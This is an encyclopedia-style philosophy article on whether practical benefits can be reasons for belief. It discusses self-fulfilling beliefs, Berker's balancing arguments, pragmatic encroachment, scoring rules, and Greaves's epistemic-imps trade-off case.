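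Beliefs can also make themselves false. Roy Sorensen describes a student who will pass if and only if he studies, and who will study if and only if he is not sure that he will pass. While he is unsure, he has excellent evidence that he will pass. But if he becomes sure, he won't study and he will fail. Earl Conee's answer to such cases is to suspend judgement, even about something your evidence supports. This suggests that an evidentialist should consider what would be true once you held a belief, as well as what your evidence supports now.

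Tal and Silva consider a view on which the evidence determines your first attitude and you then move immediately to a stable one. In the numbers game, you might believe in 16 for an instant and then move to 2 or −2. They think it is a serious drawback that this view requires people to adopt attitudes they must immediately abandon. Anyone who accepts that drawback, they argue, may as well keep a simpler evidentialism. Either way, the evidentialist would be conceding that the truth of a future belief matters, not that its benefits do.

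### Deciding and predicting

An evidentialist might also say that some of these cases are about intentions. If you can make −2 appear by believing that it will, forming the belief is much like deciding which number to display, and everyone agrees that a prize can be a reason for a decision. But the scanner reads beliefs, so deciding on −2 will win you the prize only if, in deciding, you also come to believe that −2 will appear.

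Perhaps decisions usually involve beliefs that help to make themselves true. Suppose you decide to visit your sister on Sunday because she is lonely, and so come to believe that you will visit her. Ziska argues that beliefs like this are not based on evidence about what you will do. You were thinking about whether to go, not predicting your own behaviour. You also didn't form the belief because having it would be good for you, since your sister's loneliness is a reason to visit her, not a benefit of believing that you will. Ziska therefore calls the view a non-pragmatic form of anti-evidentialism.

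An evidentialist will answer that your intention, together with your record of doing what you intend, is good evidence that you will go. Ziska responds that when an action is up to you, your intention is not such strong evidence that you must use it to predict what you will do. This is plausible for a visit on Sunday, but less so if you have cancelled the last five visits or are promising to stay married for life.

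Even if Ziska is right, the climber needs more than a belief about his own decision. He can decide whether to jump, but whether he lands safely also depends on his legs and the width of the gap. The patient can't decide to recover. Each of them needs a belief about an outcome, and the benefit of that belief depends on how much it improves the outcome.

### How much optimism helps

People seem to overestimate how much optimism improves performance. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) gave people feedback that made them more or less optimistic about a test, then measured how well they did. In one experiment, 102 people practiced by guessing the ages of strangers in five photographs. The researchers then randomly told each of them to expect a score of 70% or 30% on a real test of ten photographs. Another 48 people, who knew the feedback was random, predicted how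 each group would do and could win money for accuracy.

The researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics tests and with puzzles from the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which the reader searches a crowded picture for one small figure. The table gives the average scores.

| Test | Optimistic group | Pessimistic group | Prediction for optimistic group | Prediction for pessimistic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
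| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% | 46.7% |
| Mathematics, online again | 38.4% | 45.0% | 64.7% | 50.1% |
| Waldos found, out of 12 | 5.57 | 5.29 | 8.14 | 6.08 |

The optimistic group did not do significantly better in any of these tests. It did significantly worse in the third mathematics test, but this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for scores on the practice questions. Optimism did make people more persistent. Among the 310 people who searched in the Waldo experiment, the optimists kept at it for 15.0 minutes on average, and the pessimists for 12.4. Similarly, in an earlier study that Tenney and colleagues describe, feedback that raised students' confidence led them to complete more word problems, but not to get more of them right.

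The predictors may have overrated optimism because the experiments drew their attention to it, so in the final experiment Tenney and colleagues also gave predictors other information about the test-takers. According to The Psychologist, the predictors weighed this information quite accurately but still gave optimism too much weight.

These were short tests with little at stake, and they could have missed a small benefit. Persistence might also matter more over a year of training than over fifteen minutes of puzzles. The experiments didn't directly test recovering from an illness or jumping a crevasse. But they show that a confident belief can fail to make itself true. In the age-guessing experiment, the optimists expected to get 65.8% right and overestimated their scores by 23 points, while the pessimists overestimated theirs by less than five.

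A pragmatist can accept all this, because on her view, if a belief helps less than people expect, they have less reason to hold it. She should also want to know when optimism is useful. Participants in another of these experiments recommended more optimism for people carrying out a decision than for people still making one. This fits James's climber, who has only one way out. A climber who could also wait for a rescue party needs an accurate estimate of his chances before he decides whether to jump.

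### Why this does not help Pascal

An evidentialist could concede that, in the numbers game, a prize can be a reason to believe in −2 rather than 2. She would then accept that a benefit can be a reason to hold one belief rather than another when either would be true. She could still deny that the demon's threat is a reason to believe that 2+2=5, because believing it would not make it true.

The patient's case is harder for her because the belief that improves the patient's chances is probably false. But she can treat it as she treats the aliens' pill, and say that the better odds are a reason to acquire the belief, not a reason for the belief itself. The link between the belief and recovery makes the example more realistic than one about a demon, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

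Pascal's case lacks even that link. The patient's chance of survival depends on whether she believes, but the probability that God exists is *p* whether you wager for him or against him. Wagering may only change what you receive if he exists. James wondered whether God might "draw vital strength" from people's faith, but the God of Pascal's argument doesn't depend on anyone's belief. Faith might more easily produce the earthly benefits that Pascal promises. A convert who believes that religion will make her more honest and humble may become so partly because she believes it, and this could happen whether or not God exists.

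## Whether benefits and evidence can be weighed against each other

The patient whose confidence would improve her chances has evidence against the belief that she will survive and a strong practical reason to hold it. If both are reasons for belief, there should be some overall answer about what she ought to believe, and so some rate at which benefits make up for missing evidence. People make trade-offs like this when they accept a longer commute for better pay, but it is hard to say how much money would make up for lacking the testimony of one reliable witness.

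Schmidt (2024), in *Doxastic Dilemmas and Epistemic Blame*, describes a traditional view on which there is something you ought to believe given the evidence and something you ought practically to believe or make yourself believe, but no answer to what you ought to believe overall. On what he calls the weighing view, there is a single thing you ought to believe given all your reasons. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that attempts to explain how this weighing would work fail so badly that we should conclude that benefits are not reasons for belief at all.

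### Two kinds of tie

Suppose you wonder whether the number of books in Berker's office is odd or even. Two equally reliable friends have counted them, and one says odd while the other says even. You have strong evidence for each answer, and it is equally strong on both sides, so you should suspend judgement. Berker uses this term to mean taking a neutral position on the question, which is more than just having no opinion.

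Now suppose you know nothing about the books, but Berker offers you $1,000 to believe that the number is odd and $1,000 to believe that it is even. If these offers are reasons for belief, they are equally strong, and it seems you may form either belief. But you should not suspend judgement, because he pays nothing for that.

Equal evidence for two opposing beliefs rules out both, while equal rewards allow either. Berker calls the first pattern prohibitive balancing and the second permissive balancing. Reasons for action balance permissively. If two routes home are equally good, you may take either. Berker thinks it would be remarkable for evidence and rewards to balance so differently if both were reasons for the same thing. He holds, much as Skorupski does, that the rewards are reasons for the action of bringing it about that you have the belief, which is why they balance permissively.

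Berker also uses the tie to argue against treating the rewards as reasons to *want* the belief. If two friends you are equally close to are running for the same office, you should want each of them to win, even though only one can. You would be a poor friend if you picked one and felt indifferent about the other. Likewise, you should want each of the beliefs that would earn you $1,000. But if you can't have both, you may choose which one to acquire, and only reasons for action explain that freedom.

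### Rules for combining them

Berker argues separately against interactionist, separatist and austere pragmatists. Interactionists think that evidence and benefits together settle what you ought to believe, so they need a rule for combining the two. The obvious rule is to add up the reasons for each attitude and choose the attitude with the highest total. If each friend's testimony and each offer of $1,000 has a weight of 10, the totals are 10 for odd, 10 for even and 0 for suspending judgement, whether you have two reports or two offers. The rule therefore gives the same verdict in both cases, but you ought to suspend judgement only in the case with the two reports.

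Another rule, sometimes attributed to Pascal and James, is to let benefits decide only when the evidence is tied. In Berker's example, your friends disagree about the books, and you are offered $1,000 to believe that the number is odd or $1,000 to suspend judgement. The rule allows either. Berker thinks you ought to suspend judgement, because it pays just as well and is what the evidence supports. He thinks the same if believing pays one cent more, though presumably not if it pays a million dollars more. Tied evidence therefore already favours suspending judgement, and a benefit that led you to believe would have to override the evidence, not just break a tie.

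In a 2008 paper, Reisner proposed that benefits alone decide what you ought to believe when they are above some very high threshold, and that evidence alone decides otherwise. This has some appeal, since a small bribe would never count but your family's safety would. But suppose your two friends still disagree about whether the number of books is odd or even, and a demon will cause a disaster if you believe it is odd. He doesn't care whether you believe it is even or suspend judgement. Before the threat, you ought to have suspended judgement. Now the stakes are above the threshold, so the evidence no longer counts and you may believe the number is even. It is very strange that a threat against one belief should make the opposite belief acceptable.

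Berker notices that Reisner's paper also contains a second version of the proposal, which avoids this result. You first weigh the evidence on its own. The attitude it favors then receives a reason of a large fixed weight, which you add to the practical reasons. Suppose the fixed weight is 100 and the disaster counts as −1,000. At first only one friend has counted the books, and she says the number is even. A second friend then says it is odd, and later three more agree with him.

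| Reports so far | Believe odd | Suspend judgement | Believe even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for even | −1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| One for even, one for odd | −1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| One for even, four for odd | −900 | 0 | 0 |

You should start by believing that the number is even, and suspend judgement after the second report. So far this is sensible. But after the last three reports, believing that the number is even ties with suspending judgement, so you may go back to believing it, even though you have only gained evidence that the number is odd.

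Reisner could give suspending judgement a smaller weight in the last row, as the second-best response to the evidence. Berker replies that a small practical disadvantage of suspending judgement would cancel this weight and bring back the tie. He also thinks the weight should depend on how strong the evidence is, and in that case you are no longer weighing evidence and benefits separately.

### Counting the cost of error

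Mark Schroeder has suggested that whenever the evidence is tied, the tie gives you a further reason to suspend judgement. This would let an interactionist add up all the reasons. Berker objects that the extra reason would have to be stronger than the reasons on either side, however strong those are, and he finds it mysterious why it would be. He also thinks the proposal counts the same evidence twice.

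A pragmatist might explain the extra reason by the cost of being wrong. Suppose that a true belief about the books is worth 1 unit to you, a false one costs you 2, and suspending judgement is worth 0. If the evidence is tied, each belief has an even chance of being true, so the expected value of either is

(1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × −2) = −0.5

Suspending judgement is therefore better, however strong the evidence on each side. We can take benefits into account by adding the value of any reward or threat. If you get $1,000 for either belief and nothing for suspending judgement, either belief is better as long as $1,000 is worth more than half a unit.

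This rule also gives better results in the demon's case. If the first report makes it 90% likely that the number is even, believing so has an expected value of 0.7. This value falls to −0.5 when the friends disagree, and to −1.7 when the later reports have reduced the probability to 10%. Suspending judgement is always worth 0, so new evidence that the number is odd never makes it acceptable to believe that it is even.

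One objection to the rule is that it treats true beliefs as goods to pursue, alongside money, and many evidentialists don't think of evidence that way. It also conflicts with Berker's judgement that it would take a larger reward to justify believing that the number is odd if two friends had counted and disagreed than if you had no evidence. Under the rule, the reward would be the same, since the chance of being right is one half in both cases. But it isn't clear that Berker's judgement is correct, and the rule is neither complicated nor arbitrary. It doesn't, however, settle how many dollars a true belief about the books is worth.

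Another pragmatist, Christopher Howard, developed a model in 2020 for resolving conflicts between the two kinds of reason. Bradley regards it as a more nuanced version of Reisner's. In *Can we combine practical and epistemic reason?*, Bradley (2023) offers his own theory in reply to Berker. On this theory, the evidence determines a rational state of belief, and practical reasons can push you away from it. The result depends on the strength of the reasons on each side and on the distance between the credence that the evidence supports and the credence that would be best in practice. Bradley avoids sharp thresholds like Reisner's, at which one kind of reason stops counting. The idea of a push seems most natural for credences and is harder to apply to a prize for outright belief, since someone whose credence moves only part of the way wins nothing.

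### Pragmatists who do not combine them

Austere pragmatists don't have to weigh evidence against benefits, because they don't think evidence is a separate kind of reason. But they still have to explain why we seem to be required to suspend judgement when the evidence is tied. They might extend Rinard's point about the usefulness of following the evidence, and say that we have a practical reason to suspend judgement in such cases. Berker answers that this amounts to Reisner's two-stage rule and has the same strange results. The objection is fair if the practical reason has a fixed weight, but if its weight depends on how bad a mistake would be, an austere pragmatist can avoid those results in the way just described.

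Separatists need no rule for combining the two kinds of reason, but Berker asks them why reasons connected with truth should balance prohibitively and practical reasons permissively. They might answer that this is simply how the two kinds differ. Berker replies that many separatists ought to accept that some reasons for *action* are connected with truth, such as a reason to go to a library to read about the rules for presidential impeachment. If two libraries are equally good, you may go to either, so reasons connected with truth don't always balance prohibitively.

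A separatist could deny that reasons connected with truth ever apply to actions. She would then have to explain why those reasons apply only to beliefs, when practical reasons apply to both actions and beliefs. Berker adds that she needs to explain why practical reasons don't apply to everything else that might benefit you. Your sister's belief that you are trustworthy may be very good for you, but *you* can't have a reason to believe it on her behalf.

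### When a mistake would be costly

On another view, pragmatic encroachment, benefits and harms affect how much evidence a belief needs. Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, discusses two versions of a standard example. Hannah is driving home on Friday with a pay cheque and sees a long queue at the bank. She remembers the bank being open on a Saturday, so she thinks she can come back tomorrow. In one version, nothing important depends on when she deposits the cheque. In the other, she will lose her home unless the money is in her account by Sunday.

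To put figures on this, suppose her evidence makes it 95% likely that the bank will open tomorrow, and waiting in the queue now would cost her $10 worth of time. Let *p* be the probability that the bank will open and *L* her loss if she goes home and it doesn't. Ignoring the cost of the second journey, she should go home if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < 10, or equivalently *p* > 1 − 10/*L*

If a closed bank would cause her only $50 worth of inconvenience, *p* needs to be above 80%, and she can go home. If losing her home would cost her $100,000, *p* needs to be above 99.99%, and she should join the queue.

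Almost everyone can agree about what Hannah should do. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold that the stakes also affect what she is justified in believing. On their view, she may be justified in believing that the bank will open when little is at stake, but not when her home is, even though her evidence is the same. A simple way to set the threshold for justified belief would be to use the probability at which she could sensibly act on the belief. The risk to her home then only determines how much evidence is enough. It is neither evidence that the bank will be closed nor a benefit that she weighs against the evidence.

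A bribe doesn't change the threshold. If a stranger offers Hannah $1,000 not to believe that the bank will open, she can collect the money whether it opens or not. The offer doesn't affect what she would lose by acting on a false belief, so *L* stays the same. Leary reports a related argument by the philosopher James Fritz, who thinks that suspending judgement means leaving a question open in your later reasoning. The danger of losing her home shows that Hannah should leave open whether the bank will be closed, but the stranger's money does not. It is also much easier to imagine her suspending judgement because she thinks "What if they've changed their hours?" than because someone offers her $1,000.

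Stakes and bribes may not be so easy to separate. Alex Worsnip changes Pascal's Wager so that people go to hell only if God exists, they believe that he doesn't, and they therefore fail to pray each night. Anyone who prays nightly goes to heaven if there is one. Disbelief is then risky in the same way as Hannah's belief, because the harm comes only if the belief is false and you act on it. If Pascal's original argument offers only a practical reason, this version presumably does too, and perhaps so does the bank case. Others conclude instead that the Wager is itself a case of encroachment.

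Leary's main objection is that attitudes other than belief can carry the same kind of risk. Suppose Adima has plenty of evidence that her boss is admirable. If she admires him, she will stay late at work to impress him. There is a small chance that he is secretly a sexual harasser, and if so, she would be alone with him. This gives her a practical reason not to admire him, but it would be strange to say that her admiration is therefore unjustified, given her evidence. Leary thinks the danger to Hannah's home is likewise a practical reason against a belief that her evidence justifies equally well in both versions of the story.

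Her second example is a biologist who is confident that a bear belongs to a harmless species, but knows there is a small chance that it belongs to one that attacks people who are not afraid. This example is less persuasive, because even a small chance that an animal will kill you can make it appropriate to fear it. The example of the boss does not have this problem. Defenders of encroachment need to explain why stakes should affect whether belief is justified but not whether admiration is.

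They might point out that Hannah would naturally suspend judgement when her home is at risk. Leary's explanation is that the danger makes her pay more attention to the possibility that the bank has changed its hours. That possibility is an ordinary epistemic reason for doubt in both versions, but she has little cause to dwell on it when nothing is at stake.

### Choosing between permitted attitudes

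Quanbeck and Worsnip also deny that stakes change what the evidence justifies. As permissivists, they let benefits decide only between attitudes that the evidence permits. Fogal discusses an example of theirs, originally from Rima Basu and Schroeder, about a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, the speaker spills wine on his sleeve, and his wife smells it when he comes home. She has fairly strong evidence that he has been drinking. Quanbeck and Worsnip think she could reasonably believe this, but could also reasonably suspend judgement and ask him. The harm the belief would do is then a reason to suspend judgement.

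They would similarly say that the evidence permits Hannah to believe that the bank will open, but that when her home is at risk she ought, all things considered, to suspend judgement. This demands less of her than an ordinary bribe would, because people seem able to leave a question open when the evidence doesn't force an answer.

This view can also handle Berker's problem about the books. When one friend has said that the number is even, you may believe her. When two friends disagree, the evidence permits you only to suspend judgement. When four out of five say that it is odd, you may believe them, or perhaps suspend judgement, and the demon's threat then counts in favour of suspending. Evidence that the number is odd never makes it acceptable again to believe that it is even. The view achieves this by letting benefits count only in choosing between attitudes that the evidence permits. No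 reward could therefore make it the case that you ought to believe that 2+2=5, because the evidence doesn't permit that belief.

### Real reasons that rarely combine

Fogal accepts this role for benefits, but thinks they are also reasons for belief in the many cases where they don't affect what it is rational to think. He compares them with practical reasons to be in other states, such as reasons to be debt-free, own a home or have lower blood pressure. He sees no need to explain these away as reasons for something else. On his view, a benefit is a reason for belief in the same sense. It bears on which state would be good for you to be in, whereas evidence bears on how you should respond to the question now.

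Evidence and rewards also differ in what else they give you reason to believe or do. If you have evidence that the number of books is odd, you have evidence for whatever obviously follows, such as that there aren't exactly 200. A reward for believing that the number is odd gives you no reason to believe that there aren't 200 books, though it may give you a reason to see a hypnotist who could make you believe the number is odd. Evidence about the books gives you no such reason. Way concludes from this difference that rewards are not really reasons for belief, while Fogal thinks it shows only that they are reasons of a different kind.

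To explain why the two kinds don't usually combine, Fogal borrows an example from Bernard Williams. You order a gin and tonic, and the barman hands you a glass of petrol that looks and smells just like one. Given the facts, you ought not to drink it, but given your evidence, it would be rational to. These verdicts don't conflict, because they are answers to different questions. Fogal thinks that "You ought to believe that 2+2=5", said to the demon's victim, can be true in the sense that depends on the facts. It isn't true in the sense that concerns what it is rational to believe here and now, because the victim can't form the belief in direct response to the threat. The threat can make it rational to try to acquire the belief by some other means.

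The exceptions are cases where the evidence leaves you a choice. You may then be able to form a belief, or hold back from forming one, partly for a practical reason, so both kinds of reason help determine what you ought to believe. Even here, Fogal doesn't think most high-stakes cases are best understood as cases of practical reasons against belief. Hannah could believe that the bank will open and still join the queue, keeping the belief out of her decision much as Soter's juror keeps hers out of the verdict. According to Fogal, when the stakes are high you need more evidence to rely on a belief without checking, but no more to be justified in holding it. This fits ordinary behaviour well, since someone may have no real doubt that she locked the front door and still go back to check before a long holiday.

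In most cases Fogal and Berker would give the same advice. Both can agree that you should suspend judgement when your friends disagree about the books, and that a prize for believing one of them gives you a reason to do what you can to acquire the belief. They disagree about whether the prize is also a reason for the belief itself. Fogal says that there are practical reasons to be happy, while Berker denies that the benefit of a pleasant experience is a reason that counts in favour of having it. If "a reason to be debt-free" is just short for reasons to pay off your debts and avoid new ones, Berker's account explains everything that Fogal's does with fewer kinds of reason. To show that the phrase means more than that, Fogal would need a case in which someone has a reason to be in a state but no reason to do anything about it. Reisner's demon, who forbids you to cause the belief he demands,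 was meant to be such a case, but an evidentialist will deny that you have a reason to hold that belief.

The case of the recovering alcoholic might be more useful for deciding between Fogal and Berker. If the man's wife can suspend judgement directly because of what the belief would do to him, then a practical consideration is a reason for a kind of attitude that Berker says only epistemic reasons can support. But perhaps it is only her reason for stopping herself from drawing a conclusion, which is an action, like asking her husband where he has been. In that case Berker can accept the example without changing his view. Fogal is unsure whether to call this direct control over belief or a very immediate kind of indirect control, and he thinks little of substance depends on the answer, but it matters a good deal to his disagreement with Berker.

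## Rewards for accuracy, and trading one false belief for many true ones

Money, salvation and a family's safety are worth having whether or not the belief that secures them is true. An evidentialist might object less to a reward that consisted of true beliefs. But even someone who wants only accuracy from her beliefs has to decide how much risk of error to accept for a chance of being right, and whether to hold one false belief in order to gain many true ones.

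James's two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, are the usual starting point. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, explains why most philosophers who think of belief in terms of such aims include both. You could fully achieve the first on its own by believing every proposition and its negation, and the second by believing nothing.

### How sure you need to be

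Suppose a true belief is worth *R* to you, a false one costs you *W*, and suspending judgement is worth 0. If your credence in a proposition is *c*, the expected value of believing it outright is

*cR* − (1 − *c*)*W*

This is greater than 0 when *cR* is greater than *W* − *cW*. Adding *cW* to both sides gives *c*(*R* + *W*) > *W*, so belief is better than suspending judgement when

*c* > *W*/(*R* + *W*)

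In the earlier example of the books in Berker's office, *R* was 1 and *W* was 2, so you would need a credence above two-thirds. If *W* were 9, you would need a credence above 90%. Someone who is 80% confident that the number of books is odd should therefore believe it in the first case and suspend judgement in the second.

Two people with the same evidence and the same credence could weigh errors differently, and so disagree about whether to believe. Whether both would be reasonable depends on whether rationality allows more than one attitude to the risk of error. But both must count an error as at least as bad as a true belief is good, or they could do best by believing contradictory things. If *R* is 2 and *W* is 1, the threshold for belief is one-third, and someone with a credence of one half does best by believing both that the number of books is odd and that it is even. One of those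 beliefs must be true and the other false, for a net gain of 1.

If *R* is $10 and *W* is *L* − 10 dollars, the threshold is 1 − 10/*L*, the same as Hannah's at the bank. But her threshold reflects what she could lose by acting on a false belief, while *R* and *W* here measure only how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong.

Nobody wants to know every truth. Berker gives the example of the phone number of the 323rd person in an out-of-date directory for Wichita, Kansas. William Alston and Alvin Goldman therefore count only truths that are interesting or important. Thomas Kelly goes further and argues that rational belief can't consist in serving our intellectual goals, because we don't always have such goals. As Berker points out, a philosopher could answer that truth is the standard for judging beliefs whether or not the believer cares about it. A utilitarian can likewise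 count a pleasure as good even if you don't desire it.

### Scoring a stated probability

Someone who is 70% confident of rain can say "70%" instead of choosing between believing it will rain and suspending judgement. A scoring rule is a formula for rewarding or penalising such a forecast once the truth is known.

One common rule penalises the squared error. Count the truth as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast. A forecast of 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If your credence is 0.7 and you report *x*, your expected penalty is

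0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*² = (*x* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term on the right can't be less than 0, and it is 0 only when *x* is 0.7. So you minimise your expected penalty by reporting exactly what you think.

Now suppose the penalty is the absolute error, which is the difference without the squaring. Your expected penalty is

0.7(1 − *x*) + 0.3*x* = 0.7 − 0.4*x*

This gets smaller as *x* gets larger, so your best report is 1, although you are far from certain of rain.

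| Report, when your credence is 0.7 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that you expect the best score by reporting your actual credence. Absolute error is improper, because you expect the best score by reporting 1 if your credence is above one half and 0 if it is below. Both rules give a perfect score to a forecaster who is certain of the truth, so people can easily mistake either for a reward for honest confidence. The choice between proper and improper rules also matters when developers score language models' answers.

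Philosophers apply the same formulas to credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* discusses attempts to establish rules for rational belief this way. These attempts adapt the methods of decision theory, typically replacing money or happiness with the accuracy of a person's credences.

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) describe Bojan, who thinks the evidence about next week's weather is patchy and so has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. Whatever happens, one credence will be off by 0.6 and the other by 0.4, so the average squared error will be 0.26. If he had a credence of 0.5 in each, the average would be 0.25 either way. So he can see in advance that he would be more accurate if his two credences added up to 1, as the laws of probability require. This argument doesn't need any practical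 consideration, unlike older arguments for obeying those laws, which relied on the fact that people who break them will accept bets that are certain to lose money.

Honest reporting minimises expected squared error only if your credence has no influence on the truth. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes a student whose perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells her that her chance of doing a handstand will be exactly equal to her confidence that she can do it. Before hearing this, she had a credence of 0.5 in succeeding, on the supposition that it was true. The standard rule for responding to new evidence, called conditionalisation, is to adopt the credence you previously had on the supposition of what you have now learned, so hers should be 0.5. But with a credence of *x*, her expected squared error is

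*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*)

That is 0.25 when *x* is 0.5, and 0 when *x* is either 0 or 1. If accuracy is all that matters, she should become certain of either success or failure, and it makes no difference which. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks that certainty is the only rational attitude in such cases. Carr thinks that 0.5 can be rational, and that the calculation gives the wrong answer.

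### Emily and the imps

In 2013 Greaves described a case in which the most accurate choice looks much worse. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a nearby summerhouse. Let *x* be her credence that a child is now in front of her. In a minute, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − *x*/2.

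If Emily believes her eyes, *x* is 1 and each child in the summerhouse is as likely to come out as not. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 about each of them. If she could somehow become certain that there was no child in front of her, *x* would be 0 and all ten would come out. She could then be certain of that as well, and she would be right. Her total expected squared error over the eleven propositions is

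Believing her eyes: 0 + (10 × 0.25) = 2.5

Denying the child in front of her: 1 + (10 × 0) = 1

A compromise doesn't help. If *x* were 0.5, the total would be about 2.1. The number of children matters, because each honest credence of 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the total. With fewer than four children in the summerhouse, Emily would do better to believe what she sees. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that on some measures of accuracy the trade doesn't improve her score even with ten children, but that a similar case can be constructed for any measure.

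The case is a problem for epistemic consequentialism, the view that what you ought to believe depends on how well believing it promotes accuracy or some other intellectual good. Berker calls the view epistemic teleology, and finds it on both sides of many disputes about justification. One attraction of the view, as *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* explains, is that its defenders can say you ought to believe what fits your evidence because that gives you the best chance of reaching the truth. For Emily, though, believing what fits her evidence would make her less accurate overall. According to Joyce and Weatherson, Greaves admits that intuitions about the case are divided, and some consequentialists might think that such a trade is at least sometimes worth making. Most people, however, will find it absurd that she ought to deny that there is a child in plain view.

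### The scientist who needs a grant

Berker's main example, which involves no mind-reading, comes from Roderick Firth, in a version by Richard Fumerton. After long thought, a scientist has concluded that God doesn't exist. He wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and he is too bad a liar to fool its review board. If he got the grant, he would discover many important truths and correct many of his mistakes. Berker expects most readers to agree that it would not be epistemically rational for the scientist to believe in God for this reason, even though one belief that he thinks false would bring him many true ones.

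Berker compares the case with a standard objection to utilitarianism. A doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting his organs, but most people think this would be wrong, because a benefit to five people doesn't cancel the harm to a sixth. Philosophers say that a theory that permits the killing ignores the separateness of persons. Berker thinks that epistemic consequentialists ignore the separateness of *propositions*. He argues that when we assess a belief in one proposition, it is irrelevant whether holding it would help us believe the truth about others. He considers this objection even clearer than the ethical one, since nearly everyone accepts that it is sometimes right to harm one person to help others.

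Berker's principle does not affect the threshold *W*/(*R* + *W*), because the possible gain and loss in that case concern the same proposition. It does rule out the true beliefs the scientist would gain through the grant as a reason to believe in God, as evidentialists would expect. The grant might still be a good reason for the scientist to start going to Mass.

Consequentialists can try to avoid the problem by refusing to count truths that a belief merely causes someone to discover later. Berker asks what could justify this restriction, apart from the wish to escape his example. Process reliabilism, one of the best-known consequentialist theories, itself relies on causation, since it holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

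Another restriction comes from Richard Foley, who describes our intellectual goal as *now* believing truths and *now* not believing falsehoods. The scientist's future discoveries would then be irrelevant. Berker objects that deliberation would then make no sense. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard question wants to be right when she finishes, not when she starts. The restriction also wouldn't help with Emily, because she can form all eleven credences at once.

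Berker adds a case in which someone simply holds a false belief alongside true ones. You are thinking about a paradox made up of three propositions that are each plausible but can't all be true. You have excellent evidence that exactly one is false, but no idea which. After a few frustrating minutes you give up and go back to believing all three. If *R* and *W* are both 1, you gain 2 from the true beliefs and lose 1 from the false one, so believing all three is better than suspending judgement about them all.

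You could avoid that result by making *W* greater than 2. But if *W* is 9 and a lottery has 1,000 tickets with one winner, you should still believe of every ticket that it will lose. You will have 999 true beliefs and one false one, for a total of 990. For any finite *W*, a large enough lottery gives the same result. People can be almost certain that a ticket will lose without treating the matter as settled, so outright belief probably depends on more than the threshold. But a historian who has carefully checked every claim in her book may reasonably believe each of them while expecting that one is wrong. So it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that you know includes an error, at least when you have good evidence for each of them.

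### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson argue that Emily's trade would not make her more accurate, because Greaves counts too few propositions. They illustrate this with a weather forecast. Ankita is sure there will be one short storm next week, and gives Wednesday a 75% chance of rain and Thursday a 25% chance. Bojan forecasts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Ankita's forecasts are off by 0.75 on both days, for a total squared error of 1.125. Bojan is wrong only about Thursday, for a total of 1, so he scores better even though he didn't expect a storm. If we also score the proposition that there will be a storm that week, Ankita's total stays at 1.125 and Bojan's rises to 2.

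Emily's credences about the eleven children likewise commit her to credences about combinations of them. One such combination is that the child in front of her and a particular child from the summerhouse will either both be on the lawn or both be absent. If she believes her eyes, she gives this a credence of 0.5, which is also its chance. If she makes the trade, she gives it a credence of 0, even though it is true. Some other credences improve with the trade, such as her credence that two particular children from the summerhouse will both come out, which rises from 0.25 to 1 and is correct.

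To add all this up, list every possible combination of children on the lawn. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048. If Emily believes her eyes, she gives a credence of 1/1,024 to each of the 1,024 combinations that include the first child, one of which is the true one. Her total squared error is

(1023/1024)² + 1023 × (1/1024)² = 1023/1024

If she makes the trade, she is certain that ten children will be on the lawn without the first. That combination is false, so she gets a penalty of 1. She gets another penalty of 1 for giving credence 0 to the true combination, in which all eleven are there. Her total penalty of 2 is about twice what it would have been if she had believed what she saw.

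Joyce and Weatherson prove that if we count every proposition we can build from these combinations, Emily is still more accurate if she believes her eyes than if she makes the trade. Her average squared error is about 0.25 if she believes her eyes and 0.5 if she makes the trade. The result holds for a broad class of proper scoring rules, and adding more children to the summerhouse doesn't change it.

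This answer to Greaves is surprising and elegant, but it depends on giving equal weight to an enormous number of propositions that nobody would ever think about. If only interesting or important truths count, as Alston and Goldman propose, and Emily is interested only in where each child is, the trade still makes her more accurate about the truths that count. Joyce and Weatherson say that becoming more accurate about a few salient propositions by becoming less accurate about the rest might be justified for practical reasons, but never epistemically.

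Joyce and Weatherson also acknowledge that their proof covers only trades that require someone to become certain of one specific, false combination. Suppose Ankita rightly has a credence of 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition will definitely come true, and she can become certain of it. Her expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.0901 on the first proposition and falls from 0.25 to 0 on the second. They leave this case open, though they find it less obvious that Ankita should refuse than that Emily should. An evidentialist will say that Ankita should refuse because her evidence supports 0.9, but she would then give up a large gain in accuracy to avoid a tiny loss.

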